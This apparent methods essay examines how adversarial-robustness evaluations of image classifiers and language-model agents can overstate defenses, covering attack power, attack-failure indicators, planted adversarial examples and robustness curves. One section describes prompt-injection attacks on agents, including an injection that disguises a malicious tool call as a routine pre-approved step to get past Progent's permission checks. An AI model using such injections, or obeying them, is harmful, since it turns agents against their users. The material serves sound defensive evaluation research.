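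Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Uesato and colleagues recommend asking the equivalent question about a defense: if the model had adversarial examples, would this evaluation find them? The answer can be put into a formula. Let $V$ be the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly but that have an adversarial example within the limit, and let $s$ be the fraction of those that the attack finds. The measured robust accuracy is then

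$$\hat R=R+(1-s)V$$

Suppose two models each classify 90% of clean images correctly. The first has a true robust accuracy of 50%, so $V$ is 40%, and the attack finds three quarters of the vulnerable images. The second has no robustness at all, so $V$ is 90%, and the attack finds only a third of the vulnerable images. Both models score 60%, so readers can't tell from the score which one has no robustness.

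Many attacks may still make a weak test if they all lack the same information about the defense. The High-level Guided Denoiser, which cleans an image with a neural network before classifying it, won a competition against more than 100 attacks, none of which had access to the model. For a white-box test, its inventors prepared adversarial images on the undefended classifier and then passed them to the defended one. Uesato and colleagues replicated this test on ImageNet with pixel changes of up to 2 brightness levels, and the denoiser scored 75%. When they ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, which none of the earlier attacks had done, accuracy fell to 0%.

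The comparison with power also has limits. A statistician can calculate a trial's power in advance from the number of patients, the variability of the measurements and the smallest effect worth finding. Nobody can calculate $s$ for a new defense, because it depends on how the defense affects the attack. An author can get some idea of it from a positive control or by trying a very different kind of attack. Uesato and colleagues tried a different attack, SPSA, on an adversarially trained network. SPSA estimates a useful direction from small random changes to the image and needs no gradient. It found adversarial examples that PGD had missed for only 0.2% of images. That is reassuring, but both attacks could have missed the same adversarial examples.

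Low power also creates different incentives in the two fields. A psychologist looking for a real effect has a reason to want a powerful study, because a small one will probably miss it. Small studies still do harm in psychology, because the effects that reach significance in them tend to be exaggerated, as Hullman and colleagues explain. A defense author wants the attack to fail, and low power makes that more likely. This is closer to the position of a company testing its own drug for side effects, which also benefits if the test is too weak to find any, than to that of a psychologist hoping to discover something.

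### Many defenses against one attack

The resemblance to p-hacking returns when authors hold the attack fixed and vary the defense. Authors commonly train many versions of a defense, with different architectures, loss weights or random seeds. If they test every version with the same attack and publish the best, each version gives them another chance of a flattering result.

Suppose an author trains 20 variants that are all equally robust. Their measured scores vary around 45% with a standard deviation of 5 points, independently and roughly following a normal distribution. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is

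$$45+1.87\times 5\approx 54.3$$

The chance that at least one variant scores above 50% is about 97%. An author who publishes only the highest-scoring variant will probably report an improvement of around nine points over the typical variant, although no variant is better than any other.

The correction depends on why the scores vary. Five points is about the sampling error on 100 test images. With 1,000 images, the error falls to 1.6 points and the expected best score falls to 47.9%. Testing all the variants on the same images also helps, because an easy sample then raises every score together. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the expected gain from picking the highest-scoring variant is half as large.

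More images won't help if the attack misses more adversarial examples on some variants than on others. An author who picks the highest score is partly picking the variant on which the attack works worst. Suppose all 20 variants have a true robust accuracy of 30%, but the attack's misses raise the average score to 45%, and the highest score is about 54%. If differences in misses cause all the variation in scores, the chosen variant will score about 54% again on new images with the same attack. If misses and sampling error each contribute half of the variance, it will score about 50%. If sampling error causes all the variation, it will fall back to 45%. An attack that missed nothing would give 30% in every case.

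A weak self-chosen attack is a worse problem than p-hacking in psychology because an exact replication would not expose it. Simmons and colleagues advise reviewers who are not persuaded by a study to ask for an exact replication, with the same procedure and new participants. That works well against chance results. An exact replication of a defense evaluation would use the same attack, which would fail in the same way. Uesato and colleagues warn that models may become good at resisting the attack used in the evaluation without becoming more robust. Choosing among variants of a defense can cause this even if no author intends it.

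*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents a case of picking the best of many variants. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Some companies could test several versions privately and publish only one score, and Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model through Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could explain the gap, but a company could have published the higher score and gained four places. Because the leaderboard measures popularity, the case shows how selection works but not how much it inflates robustness figures.

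One way to correct for selection is to repeat the chosen setup on something that did not exist when the researcher chose it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tests this idea for researchers who use language models to label data and adjust the setup until the labels support their conclusion. Under its protocol, they must repeat the chosen setup on the first eligible model released after they register their plan. The equivalent for a defense is to test it against an attack that someone designs after the author has settled on a variant.

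### Which remedies carry over

Defense authors gain by running fewer attacks, so disclosure is useful but insufficient, and reviewers also need to be able to ask for attacks that weren't run. Statistical corrections that demand stronger evidence for every extra test make no sense here, because an additional attack can't inflate a worst-case score. For the same reason, the lowest robust accuracy in a multiverse analysis counts for more than the number of settings that agree. The most useful requirement to borrow is adequate power, since the claim is that an attack found nothing, and this favors positive controls. Preregistration can't ensure adequate power, because an author can register a weak attack as easily as a strong one. Hullman and colleagues similarly say that preregistration can't make up for measurements that are too noisy. One adversarial image is conclusive, so releasing the code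 and the model is more useful here than in psychology, where Simmons and colleagues thought that shared data would leave readers with too much work. For language models, that advantage depends on having people check the successful replies. Where an author has chosen among many variants, psychology's advice to report everything tried and then replicate applies almost unchanged, provided that the replication uses a new attack as well as new images.

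## How can an author show that an attack was strong enough?

Progent protects language-model agents by using ordinary code to check each tool call against a list of permitted actions. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested it on AgentDojo with a small open-weight agent, Qwen2.5-7B. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. Progent uses a language model to update its permissions as the agent works, so they then wrote an adaptive attack that disguised the malicious action as a routine, pre-approved step, hoping the model would allow it. This attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

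An attack designed to beat Progent should do better than one that ignores it. The new attack didn't, and Narisetty and colleagues write that its low success rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defense. They suspect that the attack's gentler wording made the agent itself less likely to obey the injection. They ran the whole study three times and got nearly the same averages, but a weak attack can also fail consistently. Progent's developers had reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% for their own adaptive attacks, but those targeted the same component.

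Narisetty and colleagues ran the standard attack with and without Progent, but they ran the adaptive attack only with Progent, where it succeeded 2.6% of the time. If the adaptive attack succeeded 26% of the time on an unprotected agent, as the standard attack did, its wording would be as persuasive as the standard attack's, and the 2.6% would be evidence that Progent works. If it succeeded only 3% of the time on an unprotected agent, the 2.6% would be little evidence for Progent, because there was almost nothing to stop.

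### Sanity checks

An author who doesn't know the true robust accuracy can still look for results that would be impossible if the attack worked properly. The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues lists many. The simplest test is to remove the limit on perturbation size. An attacker could then replace the image with a picture of something else, so if accuracy doesn't fall to zero, the attack is faulty. Accuracy should also never rise when the limit grows. An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step, and a white-box attack such as PGD should do better than one that can only send queries. Making the last comparison image by image is useful, because if the query-only attack breaks images that PGD missed, the gradients are probably misleading.

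The author can also double the number of attack steps and see whether the attack succeeds on more images. Carlini and colleagues also suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images. If random guessing finds an adversarial example that PGD missed, PGD clearly has room to improve. When a defense has several parts, the author can remove the ones meant to provide security and attack what remains. If the attack still fails, a part that nobody intended as a defense is interfering with it.

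An attack can pass such checks and still be too weak. For example, adding steps barely affected the pre-trained model of Hendrycks and colleagues, but adding restarts did affect it. Carlini and colleagues call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" and note that some of the strongest defenses, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, don't meet every item. Even so, *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a trend of checking for five common signs of gradient masking and treating their absence as proof that the robustness is real. The paper gives a counterexample that passes this test even though its robustness comes mainly from gradient masking.

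Authors also skip checks that would have exposed a weak attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plots the loss around an image for a defense that combines predictions at several resolutions. The surface was so spiky that ordinary gradient descent was unlikely to find an adversarial example, but it became much smoother when the researchers held the defense's randomness constant. They conclude that this plot and one other existing test would have shown that the original evaluation was untrustworthy. The error in their own attack code, which let changes exceed the perturbation limit, affects their accuracy figures but not this conclusion.

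### Six indicators of a failed attack

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) turned checks like these into measurements that software can make for any gradient-based attack.

| Indicator | What it detects | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or the software can't compute it | Treat the troublesome operation as the identity function when computing the gradient |
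| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, between the image and 100 random points very close to it | Average over many random draws |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example on the way but returned a later image that isn't one | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimization | The last 10 steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more steps or larger ones |
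| Transfer failure | The image fools the substitute model used to prepare the attack but not the defended model | Attack the complete defense |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on perturbation size | Change the loss function |

Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries had the fault that causes silent success. They reran the original attacks on seven published defenses, and every attack triggered at least one indicator. After they made the suggested repairs, none of the defenses kept more than 9% accuracy on 100 test images. Deep Neural Rejection, which had never been broken before, fell from 75% to 3% accuracy when they lengthened the attack and stopped it from getting stuck on images that the defense rejects. For comparison, they also attacked an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. Those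 attacks triggered no indicators and left accuracies of 0% and 48%, respectively.

The 9% is for k-Winners Take All, and two indicators were still active after the repairs. That warning was correct, because Tramèr and colleagues had already broken a version of the same defense almost completely by averaging over ten times as many random points.

Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD on six more published models with good reputations, including the one by Carmon and colleagues. Even with no limit on perturbation size, the attack failed on at least 2 of the 10 images tried for every model, and on all 10 for one. They call all six evaluations unreliable, which seems too strong because they did not repair these attacks or find a lower accuracy at the usual limit of 8 brightness levels. An attack that gets stuck far from the original image may still search the small region around that image well.

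Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may exist even when no indicator is active. They compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't prove that a program has none.

### Planting an adversarial example

In 2022, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a positive control. They alter the defended model so that every test image has an adversarial example, then check whether the author's attack finds one. They call this the binarization test because the altered model has only two classes. For each test image $x_c$, the evaluator does the following:

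1. Draw random variants of the image. The standard setup uses 999 from inside the allowed region and one, $x_b$, from a corner of it, where every pixel has changed by the full $\epsilon$.
2. Run the original image and all the variants through every layer of the defended network except the last. The output for each is a list of features, $f^*(x)$. These layers stay as they are, so whatever made the defense hard to attack is still there.
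3. Train a new final layer $g$ that puts $x_b$ in class 1 and everything else in class 0. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Run the attack from the defense's own evaluation on the new classifier, starting from $x_c$.
5. Draw about as many random images from the allowed region as the attack used queries, and see whether any of them lands in class 1.

The new classifier $h(x)=g(f^*(x))$ satisfies

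$$h(x_c)=0,\qquad h(x_b)=1,\qquad D(x_c,x_b)=\epsilon$$

so $x_b$ is an adversarial example within the limit, and an adequate attack should find it or another one. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 images and set the pass mark at 95%. The random search in step 5 shows how hard the task was. If guessing works nearly as often as the attack, a high score means little.

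When a defense detects adversarial images, an attack on it has to pass two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted example is one that the detector doesn't flag. The detector may rarely flag anything in this artificial task, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass. The inverted version therefore requires the attack to find an adversarial example that the detector does flag.

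Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defenses, and 11 failed. Earlier attacks had broken nine of those 11 defenses, but not the other two. One of the two was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues, whose attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of images. The evaluation code had left some normalization layers unfrozen, so the model's behavior changed while the attack ran. Zimmermann and colleagues froze the layers and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75. The attack then succeeded on every image in the test, and the defense's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

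The other newly broken defense was a detector by Yang and colleagues, who had tested it with an attack that was not designed to evade detection. That attack scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack that also made each image's features resemble those of an ordinary image. The new attack scored 99% and reduced the defense's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

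Most of these defenses were already known to be broken, so 11 out of 13 is not a failure rate for defense papers in general. All 13 turned out to be much weaker than reported, so the study also can't show how often a sound evaluation of a truly robust model would pass.

### Assay sensitivity

Drug regulators have a similar problem when a clinical trial finds no difference between two treatments. The FDA guidance *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. If a new drug does no better than a placebo, either the drug doesn't work or the trial couldn't detect that it does. One solution is to add a third group who take a drug already known to work. If they do better than the placebo group, the trial was able to detect an effect, so the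 new drug's failure is evidence that it doesn't work.

The FDA says that a trial meant to show that a drug does not cause a certain side effect should ordinarily include a treatment that does cause it, to show that the researchers would have noticed it. The altered model in the binarization test has the same purpose. The FDA also warns that researchers who hope to find no difference may have much less reason to run a careful trial.

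Past trials can sometimes take the place of a control group, but only if they had a similar design and reliably detected the effect. The guidance lists depression and angina among the conditions for which effective drugs often fail to beat a placebo. An attack's record against other models is also historical evidence, and it is weak because a new defense changes the conditions under which the attack succeeded. Carlini and colleagues advise anyone who invents an attack to try it first on a defense already known to be broken, which can expose an attack that never works. Planting an adversarial example in the new defense is a better test of whether the attack works there.

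### What a passed test leaves open

Two of the 13 original evaluations were flawed but passed the binarization test. In one, for a defense by Sen and colleagues, the attack tried to move each image away from the model's predicted label rather than the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's errors. The test could not reveal this mistake because its classifier always starts with the right answer. In the other, random search found adversarial examples for more than 75% of images even after Zimmermann and colleagues used 9,999 inner points to make the task harder, so the attack's high score was little evidence of its strength.

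Some strong attacks fail the test. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defenses scored below 95%, but the breaks are still valid. An author needs the test only when claiming that an attack found no adversarial examples because few exist.

The score also doesn't estimate the share of real adversarial examples that an attack finds. Sarkar and colleagues' attack scored 4% on the planted examples, but it must have done better on the real model. It left accuracy at about 60%, and nearly all the images that the model had classified correctly had adversarial examples. If the model classified 85% of clean images correctly, the attack found adversarial examples for roughly 29% of those images. The planted examples were therefore harder to find than the real ones. For another defense they could be easier, and an attack could then pass the test while missing most of the real ones.

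The author controls how hard the test is. More inner points make it harder, and more planted examples make it easier. The author can also move the new classifier's decision boundary closer to the planted example, which leaves a smaller region for an attack to find. Zimmermann and colleagues tried this on a defense by Mustafa and colleagues, using three attacks that had reduced its accuracy to 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As the boundary moved closer, the two weaker attacks succeeded less often, while the strongest still succeeded every time. An easier setting would have made the three harder to tell apart.

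Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest setting and making the test easier until the attack succeeds almost every time, then comparing the result with random search. This is reasonable because a test that is too hard would fail even a strong attack. But an author who follows this procedure is searching for a setting at which the attack passes, and Zimmermann and colleagues give no figure for how far the attack must outperform random search. An author could limit this freedom by reporting the score at every setting tried and by running a deliberately weak attack, such as the fast gradient sign method, through the same test, which is too easy if the weak attack also passes.

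Some defenses also need their own version of the test. The test is simplest when the network ends in a linear layer that the evaluator can retrain. Zimmermann and colleagues expect that adapting it to some other designs, such as classifiers built from generative models, will be hard or impossible. In such cases they encourage authors to design their own tests, which gives those authors another choice to make.

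### Checks for language models

A failed attack on a language model is weaker evidence for a defense than a failed attack on an image classifier, because researchers have no automated attack on language models as dependable as PGD is on image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues say this is true of their own attacks. One well-known gradient method takes 500 steps, with 512 queries at each, to find a suffix of only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Nasr and colleagues consider surviving automated attacks necessary but not sufficient, and they advise authors to spend some time trying to break their own defense by hand.

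The easiest positive control is to run the same attack without the defense. *PromptArmor* (2025), which proposes a filter against prompt injections, does this with AgentVigil, a program that writes attack templates and refines the ones that work. Against the unprotected agent, AgentVigil's best templates succeeded more often than the benchmark's ordinary attacks. The researchers then repeated the search with the filter in place, and few attacks got through. The control shows that AgentVigil can attack this agent, which Narisetty and colleagues didn't establish for their attack on Progent. It doesn't show that AgentVigil can learn to get around a filter.

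A trained attacker also needs a baseline, much as other attacks are compared with random search. *GPT-Red* (2026) compares a language model trained to attack other models with GPT-5.5, which had the same tools but no such training. If the training made no difference, a failed attack by the trained model would be poor evidence of robustness. Doing better than the baseline is still only a minimal requirement.

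The test cases need checking as well. Before accepting a case, *AutoRedClaw* (2026), a system that generates attacks on agents, checks that success would be observable, that the agent will come across the injection during its normal work, and that the attacker's goal isn't already met at the start. It also runs the case on a capable model to confirm that the attack can succeed. The Progent study shows why this last check is useful. In AgentDojo's workspace tasks, no attack succeeded even without Progent. Narisetty and colleagues found that the agent received the injections but ignored them, although it could carry out three of the six malicious goals when asked directly.

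Those tasks provide no evidence about Progent, but they make up a third of the average. Without them, the standard attack succeeds about 39% of the time with no defense and 6% with Progent, and the adaptive attack succeeds 4% of the time. However, authors who keep only the cases where one attack can succeed against one model may discard others where a better attack would have succeeded.

An evaluator who reads only an agent's replies could miss a successful attack and overrate the defense. *GreyZone* (2026) points out that an agent may appear to comply without carrying out the action, or carry it out without any sign of it in the reply. The test should therefore check the action itself, such as whether an email was sent or a file deleted.

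Authors could also plant a weakness in a language-model defense, much as the binarization test does for images. For Progent, they could instruct the model that updates the permissions to approve anything described as routine, then rerun the adaptive attack. As with images, they would need to set the difficulty carefully, because no attack would find an exception that requires a random password, and almost any attack would get through a policy that permits everything. If the disguised injection still succeeded only 2.6% of the time against the weakened model, the original 2.6% would not be evidence that Progent had stopped the attack.

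## Does a full robustness curve remove the choice of perturbation size?

An author whose attack passes every check still has to choose a perturbation size, and a defense that wins at one size can lose at another. One way to avoid the choice is to report all sizes at once. For each test image $x_i$, let $d_i$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the model get it wrong, or 0 if the model is wrong already. The robustness curve gives, for every perturbation size, the share of images that need a larger change than that:

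$$\rho(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\,d_i>\epsilon\,]$$

Suppose that for five images the smallest changes that cause a misclassification are 0, 3, 6, 11 and 20 brightness levels. Accuracy is then 80% without an attack, 60% at 4 levels, 40% at 8 and 20% at 16. An author who publishes the whole curve can't report only the size at which the defense looks best.

### Minimum-norm attacks

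PGD tests one perturbation size at a time. An author can rerun it for every point on the curve, or use binary search to find the smallest change to each image that fools the model. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) uses binary search for attacks of this kind. The search tries a smaller size when the attack succeeds and a larger one when it fails, and eight rounds are enough to narrow 255 brightness levels down to one.

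A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that makes the model err, rather than raising the model's error as far as possible within a fixed limit. One run gives a distance for every image, and the author can then find the accuracy at any perturbation size by counting the images whose distance is larger. The Carlini–Wagner attack works this way. A newer example is APGD-min, a version of APGD from Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*. It uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the nearest error and takes PGD-style steps within that radius. Whenever it fools the model, it shrinks the radius towards the smallest successful change so far. Otherwise, it widens the radius.

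The attack may return a larger change than necessary but never a smaller one, so the measured curve is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, like any robust accuracy measured with an attack.

### From spam filters to crossing curves

Robustness curves are older than most work on adversarial images. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) tested spam filters against a spammer who could add or disguise a limited number of words in each email, and repeated the test as the limit grew. Their filters were linear, so each word adds a fixed amount, its weight, to the email's score, and the spammer's best strategy is to change the words with the largest weights first. This attack is exact, so it gives the true robustness curve, which is rarely possible for a neural network.

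Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, called such plots security evaluation curves and drew two hypothetical classifiers whose curves cross because the one with higher accuracy on clean inputs loses accuracy faster under attack. They also describe a real vision system for a humanoid robot, where a defense that rejected unfamiliar-looking images helped only against small changes and caused some extra errors when there was no attack.

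Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, introduced the name "robustness curve" and hoped to separate the analysis of robustness from the choice of perturbation size and norm. They achieved this only partly for the norm. Changing the norm just stretches or compresses the curve of a linear classifier, but it can change the curve's shape when the classifier's boundary is curved. In one of their examples, every data point lies at the same $\ell_2$ distance from the boundary, so the model goes from fully robust to not robust at all at a single $\ell_2$ perturbation size. Under the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, the same model loses its robustness in several steps.

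Dong and colleagues then drew curves for 16 models, most of them defenses, and advised researchers to report results mainly as curves. Against iterative attacks on CIFAR-10, TRADES was more robust than ordinary adversarial training at an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.05 but less robust at 0.15. But 0.15 is about 38 brightness levels, nearly five times the customary limit, so this reversal would matter little to someone who cares about changes that are hard to see.

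Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found crossings at sizes that authors do use. They compared small CIFAR-10 networks from four training methods. One was adversarial training, and another was a method by Wong and Kolter that minimizes a provable bound on the error. The other two push the decision boundary away from the training images. The table gives accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attack:

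| Size (brightness levels) | Adversarial training | Wong and Kolter | Margin with adversarial training | Margin for several norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4 | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8 | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a perturbation size of 1 level and last at 8. Its curve crosses the curve for Wong and Kolter's method somewhere between 1 and 4 levels, so the inventor of either method could have picked a conventional size and reported that their method was more robust. Risse and colleagues used PGD with one library's default settings, and a stronger attack might move the crossing. To reverse the result at 8 levels, though, it would have to remove 19 points from Wong and Kolter's model and none from the adversarially trained one.

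Reporting two or three sizes doesn't solve the problem. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two finite lists of sizes with none in common, there are data and two classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every size on one list and the second is more robust at every size on the other. The proof uses artificial one-dimensional data, so it doesn't show how often this happens. They also examined 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported a single size, and five reported a few. Only five covered the range thoroughly, and three of those analyzed a certified defense that gives a guaranteed radius for each input.

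A curve can also expose a defense tuned to the perturbation size its author tests. On MNIST, Risse and colleagues found a model whose curve bends at about 0.1, the size used in training. They suggest that training may have moved the decision boundary only just past that point. Anyone who tested the model only at 0.1 would have missed the bend.

### Thirty models, four norms and no reference size

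Scionis and colleagues released the largest study of this kind in July 2026. They drew curves for 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models, using 1,000 images for each and four norms: $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$, which counts how many values change.

Their pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, three to six of which apply to any one norm. Each attack runs once without a target and once towards each of the nine wrong classes that the model ranks as most likely. Most also run from five random starting points. A run may use up to 1,000 queries, counting forward and backward passes through the model. For each image, the researchers keep the smallest change that any run found, and call the resulting curve the attack frontier.

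Running the whole pool takes a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues built combinations limited to 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 total queries per image. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives queries to whichever run improves the result most per query. It measures improvement with the optimality score of Cinà and colleagues, which compares areas under curves. They chose the combinations on 17 models and checked them on the other 13, where average optimality was within 0.4 percentage points of its value on the first 17. An evaluator can start with the smallest budget and extend the same run later.

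With 12,000 queries, the combinations came at least as close to the frontier as AutoAttack for 35 of 39 pairings of a held-out model with a norm. AutoAttack tests one size at a time, so the researchers reconstructed its curves by drawing straight lines between ten sizes, which may have made its results look slightly worse. At the customary size, AutoAttack was stronger under the $\ell_\infty$ norm by an average of 0.2 points. One ImageNet model kept 32.2% accuracy against AutoAttack and 33.1% against the 12,000-query combination, so the combination's curve was nearly a point too high at that size.

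To rank defenses without a reference size, they imagine a model that resists each image's attack for as long as the best real model in the study does. If $\rho_{\max}$ is this imaginary model's curve and $E$ the size at which it reaches zero, a defense $f$ scores

$$\mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{\int_0^{E}\rho_f(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon}{\int_0^{E}\rho_{\max}(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon}$$

They call this the Defense Optimality Index. A defense scores 100% if no other model in the study does better on any image.

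### Many rank changes but only one late crossing

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the models by AutoAttack accuracy at ten perturbation sizes. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking. Under $\ell_\infty$, all 10 ImageNet models moved at least two. Yet they report only one pair of $\ell_\infty$ curves that cross beyond the customary reference size.

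Both findings can be true because the ten sizes lie on both sides of the reference. When two neighboring curves cross, each model moves by one place, so a single crossing can't shift ten models by two places each. Most of the crossings must therefore be at smaller sizes. This is plausible because the ranking at very small sizes depends mostly on accuracy without an attack, and defenses often lose some of that accuracy in order to resist larger perturbations. An author could therefore change the ranking more easily by testing below the usual size than above it.

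There are probably more late crossings than the one reported. The ImageNet model with the highest accuracy at the $\ell_\infty$ reference size, 54.1%, ranks fourth on the index, with 75.0% against 83.9% for the leader. Without a crossing beyond the reference size, it would have to be much less accurate than the models ranked above it at small sizes to lose so much area.

Rank changes also exaggerate the differences between models. At the $\ell_2$ reference size, the CIFAR-10 models in ninth and fourteenth place have accuracies of 65.6% and 62.2%, so a change of 3.4 points can move a model five places. Only four of the 20 models were trained specifically for the $\ell_2$ norm, which may be why the 20 models' $\ell_2$ curves fall at such different rates. But some differences are substantial. One model trained for three norms at once is 11 points behind another at the reference size but slightly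 ahead of it on the index.

### What the area under a curve rewards

The index avoids a reference size by giving every size the same weight. Its numerator has a simpler meaning, because the area under a robustness curve is the average of the smallest successful changes:

$$\int_0^{E}\rho_f(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i$$

The denominator is the same for every defense, so the index ranks them by average distance to the nearest error. Adding a new defense can change all the scores, but not the order of the existing defenses. An image that needs a change of 40 levels counts five times as much as one that needs 8, even if an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed would never change an image that much.

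Suppose model A fails on every image once the perturbation reaches 10 levels, while model B fails on half of them at 2 levels and on the rest at 30. Their averages are 10 and 16, so B scores higher. At the usual 8 levels, however, A gets every image right and B only half, so B would be a poor choice against an attacker limited to small changes.

An author who stops the curve earlier gets a different answer. The area up to 16 levels is 10 for A and 9 for B, and B overtakes A only if the range extends past 18. Reporting an area instead of a single size spreads the weight over a range, but someone still has to decide which sizes matter. Scionis and colleagues recognize this when they advise considering where along the curve robustness matters for the intended use.

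Risse and colleagues measured how close images from different classes come to each other, which can guide that decision. In CIFAR-10 the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance is 0.27, or about 69 brightness levels, and in a set of German traffic signs it is 0.07, or about 18. An attacker who can change an image by that much can turn one real picture into another with a different correct label. Even at half that distance, no classifier can be robust on both pictures, because a picture midway between them is within reach of both and the classifier can give it only one label. For the closest pair of traffic signs, half the distance is about 9 levels.

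Human perception suggests another limit. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read marks on ballots, found perturbations imperceptible up to 8 levels, noticeable from 16 and easy to detect at 32. These thresholds vary with the images, so they narrow the range an author can defend but do not set a single endpoint.

### The norm still has to be chosen

A curve covers every perturbation size under one norm but gives no information about other norms. In the July 2026 study, a CIFAR-10 model trained by Gowal and colleagues ranks first on the $\ell_\infty$ index but 16th under $\ell_2$, 14th under $\ell_1$ and 13th under $\ell_0$. A model trained by Jiang and colleagues for the $\ell_1$ norm ranks first there, third under $\ell_2$ and $\ell_0$, and 16th under $\ell_\infty$. By choosing the norm, either group could publish a complete and accurate curve with its own model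 near the top.

Whether two curves cross can also depend on the norm. Risse and colleagues give an example of two linear classifiers whose curves cross under $\ell_2$ but not under $\ell_\infty$. Publishing all four curves would make the choice of norm visible, but averaging them into one ranking would require another set of weights for the norms.

### A weak attack raises the whole curve

A weak attack overstates the distance to the nearest error, so it can produce a convincing curve that is too high over most of its length. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defense that transforms images before classifying them, includes results for an attack that ignores the defense. Across five $\ell_\infty$ limits from 2 to 20 brightness levels, accuracy falls only from 76% to 59%. The paper properly calls these figures an upper bound and reports adaptive attacks separately. A reader who saw only these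 figures might mistake the gentle slope for evidence of robustness.

The shape of a robustness curve sometimes reveals a weak attack. In the ballot study, one classifier's accuracy was 0% at a perturbation limit of 64 levels and 45.3% at a limit of 255. Accuracy should never rise with the limit, so the attack must have failed at the larger one.

This warning can't appear with a minimum-norm attack, because the author counts how many distances exceed each size, and that count can't rise as the size grows, however bad the attack is. An author who draws the curve this way should also run a fixed-size attack at a few sizes and check whether it breaks any image that the curve counts as robust.

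More computation can change a ranking as well as lower the curves. Under the $\ell_0$ norm, one CIFAR-10 model scored higher than another on the index with 4,000 queries (60.3% to 59.8%) but lower with 12,000 (56.8% to 63.4%). Most of the other rankings stayed the same at all three budgets. Because extra queries can only lower a curve, Scionis and colleagues reject a new defense without running the remaining queries if its curve at 4,000 is already below an older defense's at 12,000. If the new defense is ahead, that may be only because its author used a weaker attack, so the comparison doesn't show that the defense is better.

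Their pool also contains only gradient-based attacks, and they acknowledge that it does not faithfully evaluate defenses that obstruct gradients or include steps that have none. Most of their 30 models use some form of adversarial training, against which standard attacks work fairly well. A researcher who proposes an unusual new defense would still have to design an adaptive attack before drawing the curve.

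## Should authors report every reasonable attack setting?

A robustness curve covers every perturbation size, but its author still picks the loss function, step size and other attack settings. Psychologists address choices like these with multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every reasonable version of their analysis and report all the results.

### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

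Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, demonstrated the method on two published studies. Both had reported that women's religiosity changes with fertility over the menstrual cycle, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The original researchers had to make decisions such as which days count as fertile and whether a woman who is dating one person is single. Steegen and colleagues listed five such decisions and, where they could, took the alternatives from the same researchers' other papers. Removing contradictory combinations left 120 ways to analyze the first study. Its published p-value was 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 analyses gave a significant result. In the second study, 88 of 210 did, and the results depended heavily on how the analysis classified women who were dating.

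*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) proposed a similar method that plots all the estimates in order of size, with the choices behind each one marked underneath. The paper applied it to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because people take them less seriously. Simonsohn and colleagues considered an analysis reasonable if it fit the theory, was statistically valid and didn't duplicate another. They counted 1,728 such analyses, with estimates ranging from one death fewer to 12 more. Most estimates had the predicted sign, but only 37 of those were also statistically significant.

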